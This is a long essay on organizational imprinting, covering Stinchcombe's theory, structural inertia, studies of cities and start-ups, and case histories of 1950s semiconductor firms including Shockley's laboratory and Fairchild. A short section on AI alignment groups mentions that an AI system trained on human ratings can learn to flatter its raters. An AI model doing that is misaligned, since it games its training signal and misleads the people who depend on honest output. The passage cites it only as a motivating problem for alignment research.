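# Founding imprinting: how long organizations keep their founders' original strategies

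## What the imprinting thesis claims and how it can be tested

Founding imprinting is the process by which an organization takes on features of the circumstances of its founding and keeps them long after those circumstances have changed. These features can come from the technology of the day, the founders' beliefs, the first people they hire, or investors' terms. Since the 1960s, sociologists and management scholars have used the idea to explain why organizations founded in the same period look alike, and why some keep a strategy after the reasons for it have weakened.

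The imprinting thesis is that organizations take on some features during a short formative period and keep them after their surroundings change. This is a stronger claim than that history matters, since many old arrangements survive because they are still useful or because nothing has happened to make anyone reconsider them. It is often easy to show that a feature dates from the founding, but harder to show that it outlasted the reasons for adopting it.

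### An idea from the study of birds

The term "imprinting" comes from research on animal behaviour. In 1873 the British naturalist Douglas Spalding described chicks that he had hooded at hatching to keep them from seeing. Chicks unhooded within the first days of life ran after anything that moved, including Spalding, but some that he kept hooded until they were nearly four days old fled from him in terror. The German zoologist Oskar Heinroth reported in 1911 that incubator-hatched goslings attached themselves to the first people they saw and ignored adult geese. The Austrian Konrad Lorenz made the phenomenon famous in the 1930s as *Prägung*, which English writers translated as "imprinting". He held that the attachment forms only within a short window and never wears off. Later biologists found the window less strict and the attachment less permanent than Lorenz had claimed, and many now prefer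 the term "sensitive period" to his "critical period".

In *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe made a similar argument about organizations without using the word "imprinting". He defined social structure as "any variables which are stable characteristics of the society outside the organization", such as its laws, population and institutions. He argued that the society of a given period shapes which new kinds of organization people create and how they build them, and that these original features persist, so an industry's structure today still reflects the age of its organizational form.

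His case of the building trades illustrates both parts. Organizing construction by craft requires fairly dense settlement, training in guild-like bodies outside the family, enforceable contracts, and wage workers who are free to move between employers. Agrarian societies do not normally offer these conditions. Once established, the craft form lasted partly because it suits the problems of building and partly because of tradition and vested interest.

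Stinchcombe wrote about industries and kinds of organization, and supported his argument with data on their workforces. Later researchers applied the claim to single organizations. *History in Organization and Management Theory*, a 2014 survey by Kipping and Üsdiken, traces this step to a 1975 study by John Kimberly. Others then shifted attention from the founding environment to the founder. Studying single organizations requires a different explanation of how a feature lasts. A kind of organization can persist even if every early example of it disappears, because newcomers copy the ones already in the field. Within one firm, a feature lasts only if something maintains it, such as a rule, a habit, a contract or a person.

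Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik gave the most widely used definition of imprinting in a 2013 review. In their definition, an organization goes through a brief sensitive period when it is unusually open to influence and develops characteristics that reflect prominent features of its environment. Those characteristics then persist even when the environment changes significantly.

Founding is the clearest sensitive period, but Marquis and Tilcsik argued that others can follow. A merger or near-bankruptcy may make the organization open to influence again and leave a second imprint beside the first. *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting* (Favero, Finotto and Moretti, 2016) describes what can happen to the original imprint, based on this literature. It may deepen as people commit to it, fade under new managers or poor results, or blend with later imprints. It may also survive but serve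 a new purpose. For example, Marquis and a colleague found that the branch-banking laws in force when American banks opened helped predict how much those banks took part in acquisitions after deregulation in 1978.

Recurring sensitive periods are plausible, but they make the thesis harder to refute, because a researcher can count any founding feature that lasts as imprinting and attribute any that disappears to a new sensitive period. To avoid this, the researcher has to identify the sensitive period from separate evidence, such as a change of owner, a legal reform, or a collapse in sales, before checking whether the feature survived it.

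### Why founding features last

Stinchcombe offered three reasons why an organization might keep its original form. The form may still be the most efficient one for the job. Tradition, vested interests and ideology may protect it. Or the organization may face so little competition that it can survive without outperforming the alternatives, as might be true of a well-endowed charity.

Efficiency, as a reason for a feature's persistence, fits the 2013 definition poorly. If the craft system is still the best way to put up a building, a contractor starting from nothing would choose it today, and we could explain that choice without referring to the towns of pre-industrial Europe. Founding conditions would then explain only the form's origin, since present conditions would explain why it survives. Interests and ideology, by contrast, preserve a feature that a newcomer would not choose. Weak competition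 lets an outdated feature survive but doesn't explain why anybody wants to keep it.

The American sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman offered another explanation of persistence in 1977 and 1984 with their theory of structural inertia, meaning an organization's resistance to changing its basic features. They distinguished an organization's periphery, which managers can alter fairly freely, from its core. The four core features are the mission; the form of authority, together with what members and the organization give each other; the basic technology for turning inputs into outputs; and the general marketing strategy, or more broadly the strategy towards outsiders. Readers usually take this order as a ranking, with the mission hardest to change. A newspaper can redesign its front page in a month, for example, but becoming a lobbying group would change its core. Hannan and Freeman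 argued that core changes raise the hazard of failure, which is the rate at which organizations that have survived so far fail in the next period.

Hannan later gave up the list. In *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), Hannan, Pólos and Carroll wrote that restricting the theory to these four features "now seems unfounded", and that researchers testing it had in any case claimed a very wide variety of features as core. They argued instead that the difficulty of a change depends on how much else has to change with it. They pictured an organization's formal structure as a set of codes, or rules about who does what and who answers to whom. When one unit changes its codes, existing arrangements in the units below it may no longer conform. When those units fix their arrangements, they can put further units in violation.

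If a head office changes how it measures profit, and ten departments must each spend three months rewriting their procedures, the firm spends thirty department-months reorganizing, even if all ten finish in the same quarter. In the model, this total grows with intricacy, the density of connections between units, and with viscosity, the time a typical unit takes to respond. Units that are reorganizing miss more opportunities, which reduces the organization's resources and so raises its hazard of failure. Hannan and colleagues illustrate such a cascade of changes with General Motors, where the 1920 decision to decentralize led to later changes in product policy, coordination and finance that nobody could have deduced from the original plan.

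On this view, a founding feature is hard to remove when much else in the organization depends on it. The four-item list is still a useful guide to where to look, but a feature's presence on it is not evidence that the feature resists change. Besides structure, Hannan and colleagues name three kinds of process that delay change: institutional processes, in which an arrangement gains moral standing and becomes part of the organization's identity; political processes, in which groups defend their interests; and learning from feedback over time. The first two closely resemble Stinchcombe's tradition, ideology and vested interests.

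Hannan and colleagues judge that research generally supports the basic insights of inertia theory, but the studies that Kipping and Üsdiken review give a more mixed picture. Among American airlines between 1962 and 1985, older carriers were less likely to change their core features, as the theory predicts. But airlines that had changed their core did not fail more often as a result, and those with more experience of change were more likely to make further changes of the same type. A study of Finnish newspapers over almost two centuries also found that past changes led to more change, though the effect weakened as time passed since the last one. Since change seems to lead to more change, a strategy may last thirty years partly because nobody made a first change to it.

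### Path dependence and cohort effects

Two neighbouring ideas also link the present to the past, and writers often mix them up with imprinting.

Path dependence is a process in which small, often accidental early events grow through positive feedback. In the stricter versions that Kipping and Üsdiken describe, a triggering event is followed by self-reinforcement and then lock-in, when the alternatives are effectively closed. The classic example is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because offices had machines that used it, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that an inferior standard had won in this way, though others have since disputed the story. Imprinting doesn't require positive feedback, because a feature can be fully formed on the first day and simply stay. Some researchers use "path dependence" for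 any lasting effect of initial conditions, which erases this distinction.

A cohort effect is a lasting difference between groups of organizations founded in different periods. For example, firms that enter a crowded industry tend to fail at higher rates throughout their lives than firms that entered when there was more room. Some researchers attribute this to imprinting, arguing that scarce resources at the start leave a firm permanently weaker. But the same difference would also appear if crowded years attracted less able founders, so it is not by itself evidence that firms acquired a feature at founding and kept it. Imprinting can also occur without a cohort effect, as when two firms that open in the same city in the same year are lastingly shaped by very different founders.

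A study of American record companies by Damon Phillips and Young-Kyu Kim, which Kipping and Üsdiken discuss, is a good small example of imprinting proper. Phillips and Kim examined jazz recordings made in the Midwest between 1920 and 1929 and grouped the companies by whether they were founded before or after 1917, when jazz became a commercial product. The older firms had started as high-status businesses and tended to protect that identity even when it meant losing part of the new market. When they did record jazz, they released it under pseudonyms.

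### Four questions and four rival explanations

Four questions help to separate a case of imprinting from a good story about a founder:

1. What did the organization take on at its founding?
2. What changed afterwards in its surroundings?
3. Which founding features lasted, and for how long?
4. What else could explain why they lasted?

For the older record companies, only the last question is hard to answer. They began with a high-status identity and kept it through the 1920s, even as jazz arrived. Whether this was an imprint depends on whether any of four rival explanations can account for it.

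One alternative explanation is that the feature still works. Respectability may have been worth more to an established label, with its existing customers, than the jazz sales it gave up. The best check is whether new entrants to the same market with similar resources choose the same feature. If they do, its age is incidental. The record firms pass this check only in part. Companies that started after 1917 behaved differently, but they had no older reputation to lose.

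The surroundings may also not have changed, or not in a way that mattered. Outsiders easily overestimate how much has changed. A change counts against a founding feature only if it removes some of the reasons the founders chose it. A new tax law, for example, has little bearing on whether a firm should still sell custom products. The problem is worse when firms are observed only briefly, because there is less time for anything to change. Kipping and Üsdiken urge caution for this sort of reason about a well-known set of studies of Silicon Valley start-ups and their founders' employment models, since none of the firms was more than ten years old at the time of the research.

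Survivorship is the most important explanation to rule out, because it can create the appearance of persistence where there is none. Suppose a hundred firms start with some feature, and fifty keep it and fifty drop it. If forty of the keepers survive but only twenty of the others, a study of the sixty survivors will find that two-thirds of firms kept the feature, when only half did. Inertia theory predicts a bias in this direction, since it holds that changing an organization's core raises its risk of failure. The airline results suggest that the bias may sometimes be small. If the firms that kept their original features were more likely to fail, studying only survivors would instead understate persistence. Researchers can avoid both errors by following a whole set of organizations from the start, including those that fail.

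The remaining possibility is that the same people are still in charge. A founder who believed in a strategy at thirty may still believe in it at sixty and have the authority to insist on it. Persistence that depends on one person can still fit the 2013 definition, which requires only that the feature persist, by whatever means. Favero and colleagues make the founder's role central to their account. In their view, founders actively spread and defend their "cognitive frames", the schemes through which they interpret ambiguous signals, while other people in the firm promote different ones. An apparent imprint is the current result of this competition. They warn that the stamp metaphor makes imprinting seem automatic and hides the part that people play.

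So the founders' continued presence may be a mechanism of imprinting and need not be a competing explanation. If the feature disappears when the founder leaves, it belonged to the founder and not to the organization. If successors keep it, something else must be sustaining it by then, such as hiring, routines or doctrine. A founder's departure is therefore the most informative event for distinguishing the two, though the reasons for it matter. Boards that want a new strategy may dismiss the founder to get one, in which case the desire for change caused the departure. Founders may equally keep their posts because the old strategy is doing well.

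### The historians' criticism

Answering any of the four questions requires knowing what happened between the founding and the present, and imprinting research has often lacked this knowledge. Kipping and Üsdiken complain that imprinting researchers "take only a view back from the present to a kind of stylized past", showing little interest in the historical setting of the founding and skipping what has happened since. Most of the studies are quantitative and reduce history to a variable, such as the founder's professional background. Kipping and Üsdiken found almost no work on imprinting among research that takes historical context seriously, which surprised them because Stinchcombe had strongly supported historical methods.

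Their sharpest example is Victoria Johnson's 2007 account of the founding of the Paris Opera, which did use documents from the period. Johnson compared Louis XIV, as a powerful stakeholder, to modern venture capitalists and philanthropists. Kipping and Üsdiken object that this forces present-day notions onto the seventeenth century. Favero and colleagues accept that the comparison is an anachronism but blame much of it on the theory Johnson inherited. They argue that if the past is treated as a fixed variable acting on the present, only what survives of it matters, and what survives will naturally fit today's categories.

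For testing the thesis, the lack of evidence between the founding and the present is the more serious of the two problems. Observations at only those two dates cannot distinguish a feature that never changed from one that managers abandoned and later revived. They also miss failed attempts to change it. A strategy that survived three serious attempts to replace it is much better evidence of an imprint than one that nobody questioned, and only a dated record of decisions will show which happened. Kipping and Üsdiken rightly do not want to replace the statistical work. A single company history can cover the intervening years, but historians tend to write about companies that lasted, so the survivorship problem returns.

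### Research agendas in AI alignment

The thesis is also relevant to a much younger kind of organization, the AI alignment group. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system may learn to satisfy the stand-in instead. For example, a system trained on human ratings can learn to flatter the raters. Several organizations work mainly on this problem, and some began with a single idea about how to solve it.

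Such an idea usually takes the form of a research agenda, a set of connected problems that people pursue because of stated beliefs about what will matter. Each belief must be roughly true for the agenda to be worth pursuing. For example, a group that sets out to make neural networks safe by reading their internal workings assumes that the AI systems that matter will be neural networks, that people can break the computations inside them into understandable parts, and that the methods for doing so can still work as the systems grow. If the last assumption proved false, the group might still produce good science, but it would have lost its original reason for choosing this work over other work.

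Agendas of this kind suit the four questions well in one respect. Alignment researchers often publish their premises, so the date and content of the founding belief are on record, whereas business founders seldom write down what would have to be true for their strategy to make sense. The rival explanations also apply here. An agenda may persist because it is still the best option available, or because the people who wrote it still run the organization. Organizations that lost faith in their agendas may have closed and so be missing from the evidence.

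It is harder to tell whether circumstances have changed in AI research than in business. A historian of a manufacturing firm can often point to the year when a rival's product made the old one obsolete. There may be no such year for a belief about future AI, because many of the premises concern systems that nobody has built yet. These premises tend to become less plausible gradually, and competent people disagree about how much less plausible they have become. A researcher who keeps to the founding agenda may therefore be showing the effect of imprinting, or may simply have weighed the evidence differently.

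## Industries, cities and start-ups marked by the period of their founding

An organization can keep features of its founding period even if it never had a strong-minded founder. Everyone who opened a shop or built a railway in a given decade had to work with the labour, law and transport of that decade. If their organizations still look alike generations later, no single person's beliefs can explain the resemblance.

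### Older and newer industries

Stinchcombe began by observing that organizations of one kind tend to appear in bursts, and that a later burst often brings a different version. One of his examples was the American college fraternity, a private society of male students, which spread in three waves. The first came mainly in northern liberal arts colleges, around the 1840s. The second came in the South after the Civil War, and students in Virginia alone started five national fraternities between 1865 and 1869. In the third, roughly from 1900 to 1920, students excluded from the older societies formed their own. Black students at Cornell founded Alpha Phi Alpha in 1906, and Jewish students in New York founded Sigma Alpha Mu in 1909.

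Stinchcombe attributed the differences between founding periods to the economic and technical conditions of the time, the elites who control the resources a new organization needs, and its ties to the labour market, according to *Social Structure & Organizations*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's guide to his essay. Fraternities also needed a supply of students, which changed as colleges admitted new groups. Most national fraternities dropped their formal racial and religious bars in the middle of the twentieth century, yet Alpha Phi Alpha, which opened its membership in the 1940s, is still predominantly Black. That looks like an imprint, but its members may simply still value what the founders wanted, in which case the fraternity's age explains little.

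Stinchcombe sorted American industries by the era in which their way of organizing work took shape, and compared their labour forces in the mid-twentieth century. Farming, retail trade and construction took shape before the factory. Textiles became a factory industry early in the nineteenth century, the railways developed some decades later, and industries such as air transport date from the twentieth century.

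His measures track how far an industry had moved away from the household. The first counts the self-employed and family labour, meaning people who work without pay in a relative's business. Such work remained common in industries that predate the factory and was rare in later ones. A second group covers administration: whether owners or salaried officials run the business, how many of the administrative staff are clerks, and how many of the people in authority are trained professionals. Administration changed with the railway age, because a railway had to coordinate trains, freight and money across hundreds of miles and so needed files and clerks in a way that a mill did not. Professional staff became prominent in industries that formed later still. The industries therefore differ in steps, each corresponding roughly to what was new when the industry formed.

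Stinchcombe attributed such stability to the same mixture of efficiency and tradition as in the building trades, in the summary printed with *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (1986), a reprint of part of his essay. We cannot tell the two causes apart from a labour-force table, because either one would keep family labour on farms and clerks in railway offices.

Farming shows how hard it is to tell an imprint from a form that lasts because it still works. The family was the original unit of work, and well over a century later, after tractors, chemical fertilizer and national markets, well over nine in ten American farms are still family farms by the US Department of Agriculture's count. But the economists Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck argued in *The Nature of the Farm* (1998) that families go on running farms for a reason unrelated to age. Crops have seasons, so a worker can't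 specialize in one task all year, and weather makes it hard to tell a lazy hired hand from an unlucky one. A family that keeps the profit needs no supervisor. Where producers have brought nature under control, as in raising chickens indoors, large companies have taken over much of the work. If Allen and Lueck are right, farming kept its old form where it still worked and lost it where it stopped working, which is close to the opposite of imprinting.

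Of the four rival explanations, the industry comparison is weakest at ruling out continued usefulness. Survivorship is a smaller concern, because the claim is about the industry as it now stands, regardless of who is in it. Continuity of leadership is barely a concern, because the comparison covers periods longer than anyone's career, such as 1800 to 1950 in farming.

### How newcomers keep an old pattern alive

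With that much turnover, an old pattern lasts only if newcomers adopt it. A simple calculation shows how much depends on them.

Suppose an industry has a hundred firms, eighty of them organized by craft, and each year five per cent of the firms close and the same number open. After thirty years, only about twenty-one of the original firms remain. If each new firm copies an existing one picked at random, the expected share of craft firms is still eighty per cent. If new firms instead compare the alternatives themselves and half choose the craft form, the share falls to about fifty-six per cent, even though no firm has changed its structure. The industry's pattern therefore depends mostly on what new firms do, and whether existing firms keep their structure matters less over time.

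New firms have good reasons to copy existing ones. A central idea of Stinchcombe's essay is the "liability of newness", the tendency of new organizations, especially new forms of organization, to fail early. According to Talking About Organizations, it is hard to get people inside and outside a new form of organization to understand, share and act out its structures. A builder who opens a conventional firm avoids much of this difficulty. Carpenters are already trained, electrical subcontractors know what a subcontract is, and the bank has lent to similar firms. A builder who wants to replace the crafts with salaried general workers must train them and persuade everyone else to deal with an unfamiliar kind of firm.

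In this example the new builder may never look at a competitor. The labour market and contract law supply the old form, so "imitation" is a loose name for it. Similarly, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell separated copying under uncertainty, when managers model their organization on one that seems successful, from pressure by the state or powerful partners and from the shared training of professionals. All three make organizations in a field resemble each other. But copying should weaken once a better example becomes visible, whereas a form that licensing rules require will last until somebody changes the rules.

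A population of organizations can keep an imprint that each generation of entrants adopts, even if no single organization is imprinted, and individual organizations can be imprinted without the population sharing an imprint. Stinchcombe's industries are evidence of imprinting in populations, but they provide very little evidence about whether any particular firm resists change.

The best evidence for population-level imprinting would come from entrants who were free to choose another pattern and had no practical need for the old one. Filling stations come close. They are a twentieth-century business selling a twentieth-century product, yet many of the Americans who ran them were self-employed, as shopkeepers had long been. The trade may have inherited this pattern from shopkeeping, or filling stations may just be small enough for one family to run.

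### Board ties in American cities

In *The Pressure of the Past* (2003), Christopher Marquis studied a clearer case, because the founding condition, slow travel, disappeared at an easily identified time. He looked at interlocks, the ties that form when one person sits on the boards of two companies. In the early twentieth century, the fastest trains between New York and Chicago took most of a day, and crossing the country took several days. Companies that wanted directors to attend meetings therefore chose people who lived nearby, usually executives and bankers from the same city. Once passenger flights became common, a director could cross the country and return within two days.

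Marquis compared the board interlocks of large companies across American cities. A tie is local when both companies have their headquarters in the same city, and a city's network is more local when more of its companies' ties are local. He found that networks remained more local in cities whose business communities formed before air travel than in cities whose communities formed later. Companies founded in the older cities after air travel had become common also tended to build local networks like those of their older neighbours.

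This second finding makes the study useful. A firm founded in the 1920s might keep its local directors out of inertia. But a firm founded in the same city in the 1970s had no such habit to keep, and air travel allowed it to recruit directors from elsewhere, so it must have picked up the practice from the city. One plausible explanation is that executives in an older city meet at the same clubs and on the boards of the same hospitals and museums, and a young company looking for a respected director finds one there.

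The study does better on the four questions than the industry comparison. A local network formed in the founding period and lasted for decades, even though cheap flights removed the main reason for it. A few long-serving founders can't account for this pattern, since it appears in companies of different ages.

Here too, the pattern may persist because it is still useful, since distance was only one reason to prefer local directors. A local director can drop in between meetings and may know which supplier is about to fail. If older cities have denser business communities, local ties may be more useful there, and a newcomer weighing the options would choose them too. Any comparison also has to allow for city size, because a city with fifty headquarters offers many more possible local ties than a city with five.

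Some of the resemblance between young and old companies may come from the old companies reaching out, rather than the young ones imitating them. When an executive of an old company joins the board of a new one, the interlock gives both companies a local tie. In that case, the city's pattern would still date from the age of trains, but established directors would be maintaining it. Researchers could test this by looking at whom young companies recruit when no older neighbour is involved.

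### Ventures born in unpredictable markets

Neither study shows that an individual firm absorbed something from its founding period and kept it throughout its life. Motley, Eesley and Koo (2023) looked for this in *Born into chaos*, using a survey of university alumni that covers 1,060 ventures founded over several decades. They asked how each venture's market at founding affected what happened to the venture when that market later changed. They studied environmental dynamism, or how unpredictable changes in a venture's surroundings are for its decision makers, and looked at whether it rose or fell over the venture's lifetime. Much of the earlier work on young firms looked instead at sudden jolts, such as a new regulation or a financial crisis.

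Motley and colleagues argue that the period acts through the founding team's functional diversity, the extent to which founders come from different lines of work such as engineering, sales and manufacturing. A diverse team collects more information and argues more about what it means. An unpredictable market sharpens these arguments, which exposes doubts and lowers confidence, so the team becomes cautious and slow to commit. Caution helps in such a market, they argue, because a venture that has not yet spent its money can still change its plan. Success leads the team to keep making decisions this way until it becomes part of how the firm operates. The firm then hires people who fit and pushes out people who don't.

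If that is right, the same habit should help in a market that becomes even less predictable, and hurt in one that settles down, where quick central decisions and routine work better.

The results fit both predictions, but for different outcomes. Where dynamism rose over the venture's life, the combination of an unpredictable start and a diverse team was associated with longer survival. Where dynamism fell, the same combination was associated with a lower chance of a positive exit, which in start-up research usually means a stock-market listing or a good sale. These results don't show that turbulence is good for young firms in general. Survival and a good exit also aren't the same as growth, and a cautious firm can survive for years without being sold.

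The falling-dynamism result is stronger evidence for imprinting. When the market becomes more turbulent, a habit learned in turbulence is useful again, so its survival needs no special explanation. When the market calms down, the habit is no longer useful, and keeping it appears to hurt the venture. The habit is therefore much less likely to have survived because it was still useful, which is the main difficulty with the evidence from industries and cities. The survey also reduces survivorship bias, because alumni can report closed ventures that a list of existing companies would leave out, although some may not mention a venture that failed after six months.

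This study is weakest at ruling out the explanation that the same people are still in charge. Many of these ventures were presumably still run by their founders, and a team that argued at length in its first year may do so in its tenth because its members are the same. Motley and colleagues have a partial answer. If only temperament mattered, a diverse team that began in a calm market should cope with later turbulence about as well as one that began in a chaotic market, but the effect they found depends on the two founding conditions together. Something about the start therefore seems to matter beyond the people, though it may be something the founders learned and would take with them when they left. Teams were also not randomly assigned to markets, so founders who chose to enter a chaotic market with a mixed team may already have been unusually cautious or patient.

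There is also reason to doubt that slow decisions suit turbulent markets. In a 1989 study of eight microcomputer companies in a fast-changing industry, Kathleen Eisenhardt found that the better performers decided quickly, while using more information and considering more alternatives than the slow ones. Diversity might help for another reason, such as giving a firm a wider view of the market. Motley and colleagues write only that the lasting influence of founding conditions on internal processes "appears to underlie" their results. Their evidence that the founding period affects later performance is stronger than their evidence about which habit produces the effect. Observing an imprint directly would require knowing what a firm decided to do when it opened and tracking whether it kept doing it.

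## Four early semiconductor firms and the strategies they began with

The transistor makers of the 1950s are useful for studying founding strategies closely because their technology changed completely within about fifteen years and some of them left good records. In *The Nature, Sources, and Consequences of Firm Differences*, Holbrook, Cohen and colleagues (2000) used archives, interviews and insiders' accounts to follow four American firms: Sprague Electric, Motorola, Shockley Semiconductor Laboratories and Fairchild Semiconductor. They chose these four partly for their records and partly because the firms had different backgrounds and fates.

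A transistor is a small electrical switch or amplifier made from a semiconductor, a material such as germanium or silicon that conducts electricity better than an insulator but worse than a metal. Researchers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built the first one in December 1947. An antitrust agreement led AT&T to license the invention to anyone who paid a $25,000 advance on royalties, and Bell Labs taught the basics at symposia in 1951 and 1952. New firms could start with much the same technical knowledge, so differences in how they used it probably had other causes.

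Two later changes tested the firms' choices. In the late 1950s manufacturers began to move from germanium to silicon. In the 1960s they moved from circuits assembled from separate parts to the integrated circuit, which has all its parts in a single piece of silicon.

### Sprague Electric and Motorola

Sprague and Motorola were both founded in 1928, so they were about twenty years old when they began working on transistors. Their formative period as semiconductor firms came when they entered the industry, and they brought habits from making other products.

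Sprague made capacitors and sold many of them to the military. Its founder, R. C. Sprague, expected transistors to change how customers used his capacitors, and he believed the firm's skill at mass-producing small, reliable parts would carry over to transistors. In 1954, impatient with progress in its own laboratory, the firm licensed a transistor from the electronics company Philco. Philco used an electrochemical process to etch a thin spot into a piece of germanium and plate it with indium. Sprague already used such processes to make capacitors, and its military and computer customers wanted the high frequencies this transistor could handle.

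Research and manufacturing at Sprague became separated early. By the mid-1950s the company had more than 300 people in research and engineering, but most worked on capacitors. In 1956 it hired a whole team from Philco to run a new transistor plant in Concord, New Hampshire, away from the laboratory. R. C. Sprague knew little semiconductor physics, yet he controlled research policy "with a rigid hand" and often overruled his head of research.

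When the industry turned to silicon, Sprague kept making hybrid circuits, in which workers attach separate transistors to a ceramic base with printed wiring. The founder's son John, who had a Stanford doctorate in semiconductor physics, joined in the late 1950s and saw that the firm had to learn the new silicon methods. He began with six researchers. In 1962 his father hired an entire team from Westinghouse, which got silicon devices into production but worsened relations between the laboratory and the plant. John then moved all semiconductor research into another plant, where many employees quit because they didn't want to work under a research man. Meanwhile Sprague had become the only remaining supplier of electrochemical transistors, and the profits made them harder to give up. Losses began in the late 1960s, conglomerates bought the firm twice in the 1970s, and it dissolved in the mid-1980s.

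Motorola made car radios and, during the Second World War, the Army's Walkie-Talkie. Its research director, Daniel Noble, insisted on building expertise in semiconductors and chose Phoenix, Arizona, for a new laboratory in 1948. By 1954 the laboratory had more than 800 staff. They mostly took technology others had discovered and made it work in Motorola's own equipment, starting with transistors and rectifiers that could handle the power a radio needs. Noble and the founder, Paul Galvin, required the laboratory and the equipment divisions to stay in constant contact.

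By the mid-1950s Motorola's own demand for semiconductors could no longer support the laboratory, so Galvin and Noble decided to sell to other firms. As production grew, it too drifted away from research. In 1958 Noble hired Les Hogan, a Harvard physicist, who reorganized the division into product groups that each handled both research and production. Motorola's engineers liked hybrid circuits for much the same reasons as Sprague's, but by the end of the decade they were also working on more radical designs. They struggled with integrated circuits for years. In 1967 Motorola held about 12 per cent of that market, roughly a third of Fairchild's share, but in the following decade it became one of the world's largest chip makers. It stayed in the business until 2004, when it spun off its chip division as Freescale.

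The two firms were very similar. Both supplied the military, had early access to Bell Labs, favoured hybrid circuits, and worked far from northern California, where engineers were sharing the new methods. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that Motorola did better because it committed early to a broad research programme and built up enough sales to pay for it. Its equipment divisions also helped it anticipate what customers would want next. They add that a definitive explanation is impossible and that luck mattered.

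Another difficulty with this comparison is that a firm's origins can be used to explain either result after the fact. Here, Sprague's background explains why it failed to change, and Motorola's explains why it succeeded. The comparison tests this kind of explanation only if researchers can say beforehand which backgrounds make change easier.

### Shockley's laboratory and the four-layer diode

William Shockley led the Bell Labs group that produced the first transistor, and soon afterwards invented a better design, the junction transistor. By 1954 he was frustrated that Bell Labs had passed him over for promotion. In September 1955 he and Arnold Beckman, who owned an instrument company, agreed to found a semiconductor division in California. Its purposes included "the development of automatic means for production of diffused-base transistors", according to Michael Riordan's history in The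 Electrochemical Society Interface (2007). Workers make a diffused transistor by letting impurities seep into hot silicon to form very thin layers. Bell Labs had built such transistors but had not put them into production.

Shockley began with a manufacturing goal but staffed his company as a research laboratory. Of 37 employees in 1956, twelve had doctorates and only four were designers or production staff. Shockley was a theorist who regarded production as secondary and preferred to leave it to other firms. Gordon Moore, a chemist who joined as employee number 18, recalled in *The Accidental Entrepreneur* (1994) that Shockley once told a group of PhDs to set up and run a production line to find out whether they suited the business. The product was still in early development at the time.

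He also put a few researchers on a secret project and told the others only that it might be as important as the transistor. Then, in 1957, he dropped the diffused transistor for the four-layer diode, on which he held the patent. The diode has four alternating layers of silicon and two terminals. It blocks current until the voltage reaches a certain level, called the breakdown voltage, when current suddenly flows, so it works as a simple switch.

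Despite its simplicity, the diode was hard to make. Workers had to polish both sides of a silicon wafer until they were exactly parallel, then diffuse impurities from both sides at once. Small errors let the impurities reach uneven depths, so the breakdown voltage varied from one diode to the next. Moore, the physicist Robert Noyce and others thought the project far too hard for such a young company. Moore remembered that some of them also didn't see where the diode would fit in.

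Shockley's idea had merit. General Electric brought out a related four-layer switch with a third terminal at about the same time, and it became a standard part for controlling electric power. Shockley's staff objected that a new firm with few production engineers should not attempt his idea first.

The conflict was also about Shockley himself. After a minor problem at the company, he wanted the whole staff to take lie detector tests. During one of Beckman's visits, he unexpectedly announced that he could take his people elsewhere if Beckman wasn't enthusiastic. Over several dinners, a group of employees then asked Beckman to find Shockley a position, perhaps a professorship at Stanford, from which he could give technical advice without managing anyone. But Shockley had won the Nobel Prize the previous autumn, and Beckman, who had also taken other advice, decided he could not remove him from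 management. He told the group that Shockley was in charge. Eight of them resigned in September 1957.

Shockley carried on with the diode. By 1959 he employed just over a hundred people, twice as many in research as in production. He ignored the industry's move towards miniature circuits, while his company advertised the diode as the first "solid circuit" in electronics. According to the Computer History Museum's *1956: Silicon Comes to Silicon Valley*, the firm never made a profit. Beckman sold it in 1960 to Clevite, an Ohio company, and Shockley took a professorship at Stanford. Clevite sold it to ITT in 1964, and ITT closed it in 1967.

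The Shockley case fits the imprinting thesis rather badly, though it looks like a clear example of a founder's conviction outlasting the evidence. The plan that Shockley and Beckman agreed in 1955 lasted less than two years. Shockley's preference for novel devices of his own invention did last, but he had brought it with him. Riordan traces the diode to a goal Shockley had taken up at Bell Labs two decades earlier. Because Shockley ran the laboratory until Beckman sold it, the case can't show whether the organization had adopted his conviction or merely followed his orders.

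### Leaving instead of changing the firm

The eight hoped that a single employer would hire them as a group, and one of them wrote to an acquaintance at a New York investment bank for help. The bankers told them to start their own company, which they had not planned to do. Moore recalled that this suited them partly because they had all bought houses and would not have to move. The bankers approached more than thirty companies, all of which refused. They then met Sherman Fairchild by chance, and his company, Fairchild Camera and Instrument, put up about $1.3 million. Each of the eight invested $500, roughly a month's salary.

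Their new firm, Fairchild Semiconductor, set out to make double-diffused silicon transistors, the product Shockley had abandoned. It had one in production within months. So the strategy Beckman had agreed to fund at Shockley's laboratory survived, but in a different organization.

A departure like this can preserve a rejected strategy because the people who leave are the ones who believe in it. In Shockley's laboratory, the minority who wanted to make transistors had to persuade either Shockley or his backer, and they failed with both. Fairchild's founders all wanted to make transistors, and they could hire people and buy equipment to do it.

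The same sorting makes the old organization less likely to change. The eight equalled nearly a quarter of the research staff, which had numbered 34 earlier that year, and many other employees soon followed. Those who stayed were on average more willing to work on the diode, and the people best able to argue against it had gone. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman made the general point that when leaving is easy, the members most likely to press for improvement may be the first to go. A researcher who followed only Shockley's firm would see its strategy persist but would miss that much of the disagreement had moved to a nearby firm.

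Researchers had taken ideas to other firms before. At Bell Labs, managers including Shockley had long rejected Gordon Teal's proposals for growing pure single crystals of semiconductor. Teal moved to Texas Instruments, which in May 1954 showed the first silicon junction transistor. Such moves require that engineers are free to join or found a competitor, that someone is willing to fund them, and that patents do not block them. All three conditions held fairly well in the 1950s semiconductor industry.

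The eight also carried away a lesson about method. At Fairchild, as Holbrook and colleagues describe it, each research group worked on a particular step of the production process, and by 1960 the laboratory had 400 researchers, most of them in development work. Noyce followed what he called the theory of least knowledge: make an educated guess at a solution, and do research only if the guess fails. (Moore's memory is less tidy. He credited their first general manager with teaching them to keep manufacturing separate from the development laboratory.)

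The approach soon produced results. In December 1957 the physicist Jean Hoerni wrote down the idea of leaving a protective layer of oxide on the silicon instead of stripping it off. Developing the equipment to try this took more than a year. Hoerni's idea led to the planar process, which made transistors more reliable, and in 1959 Noyce worked out how to use the same oxide layer to carry the wiring of a whole circuit.

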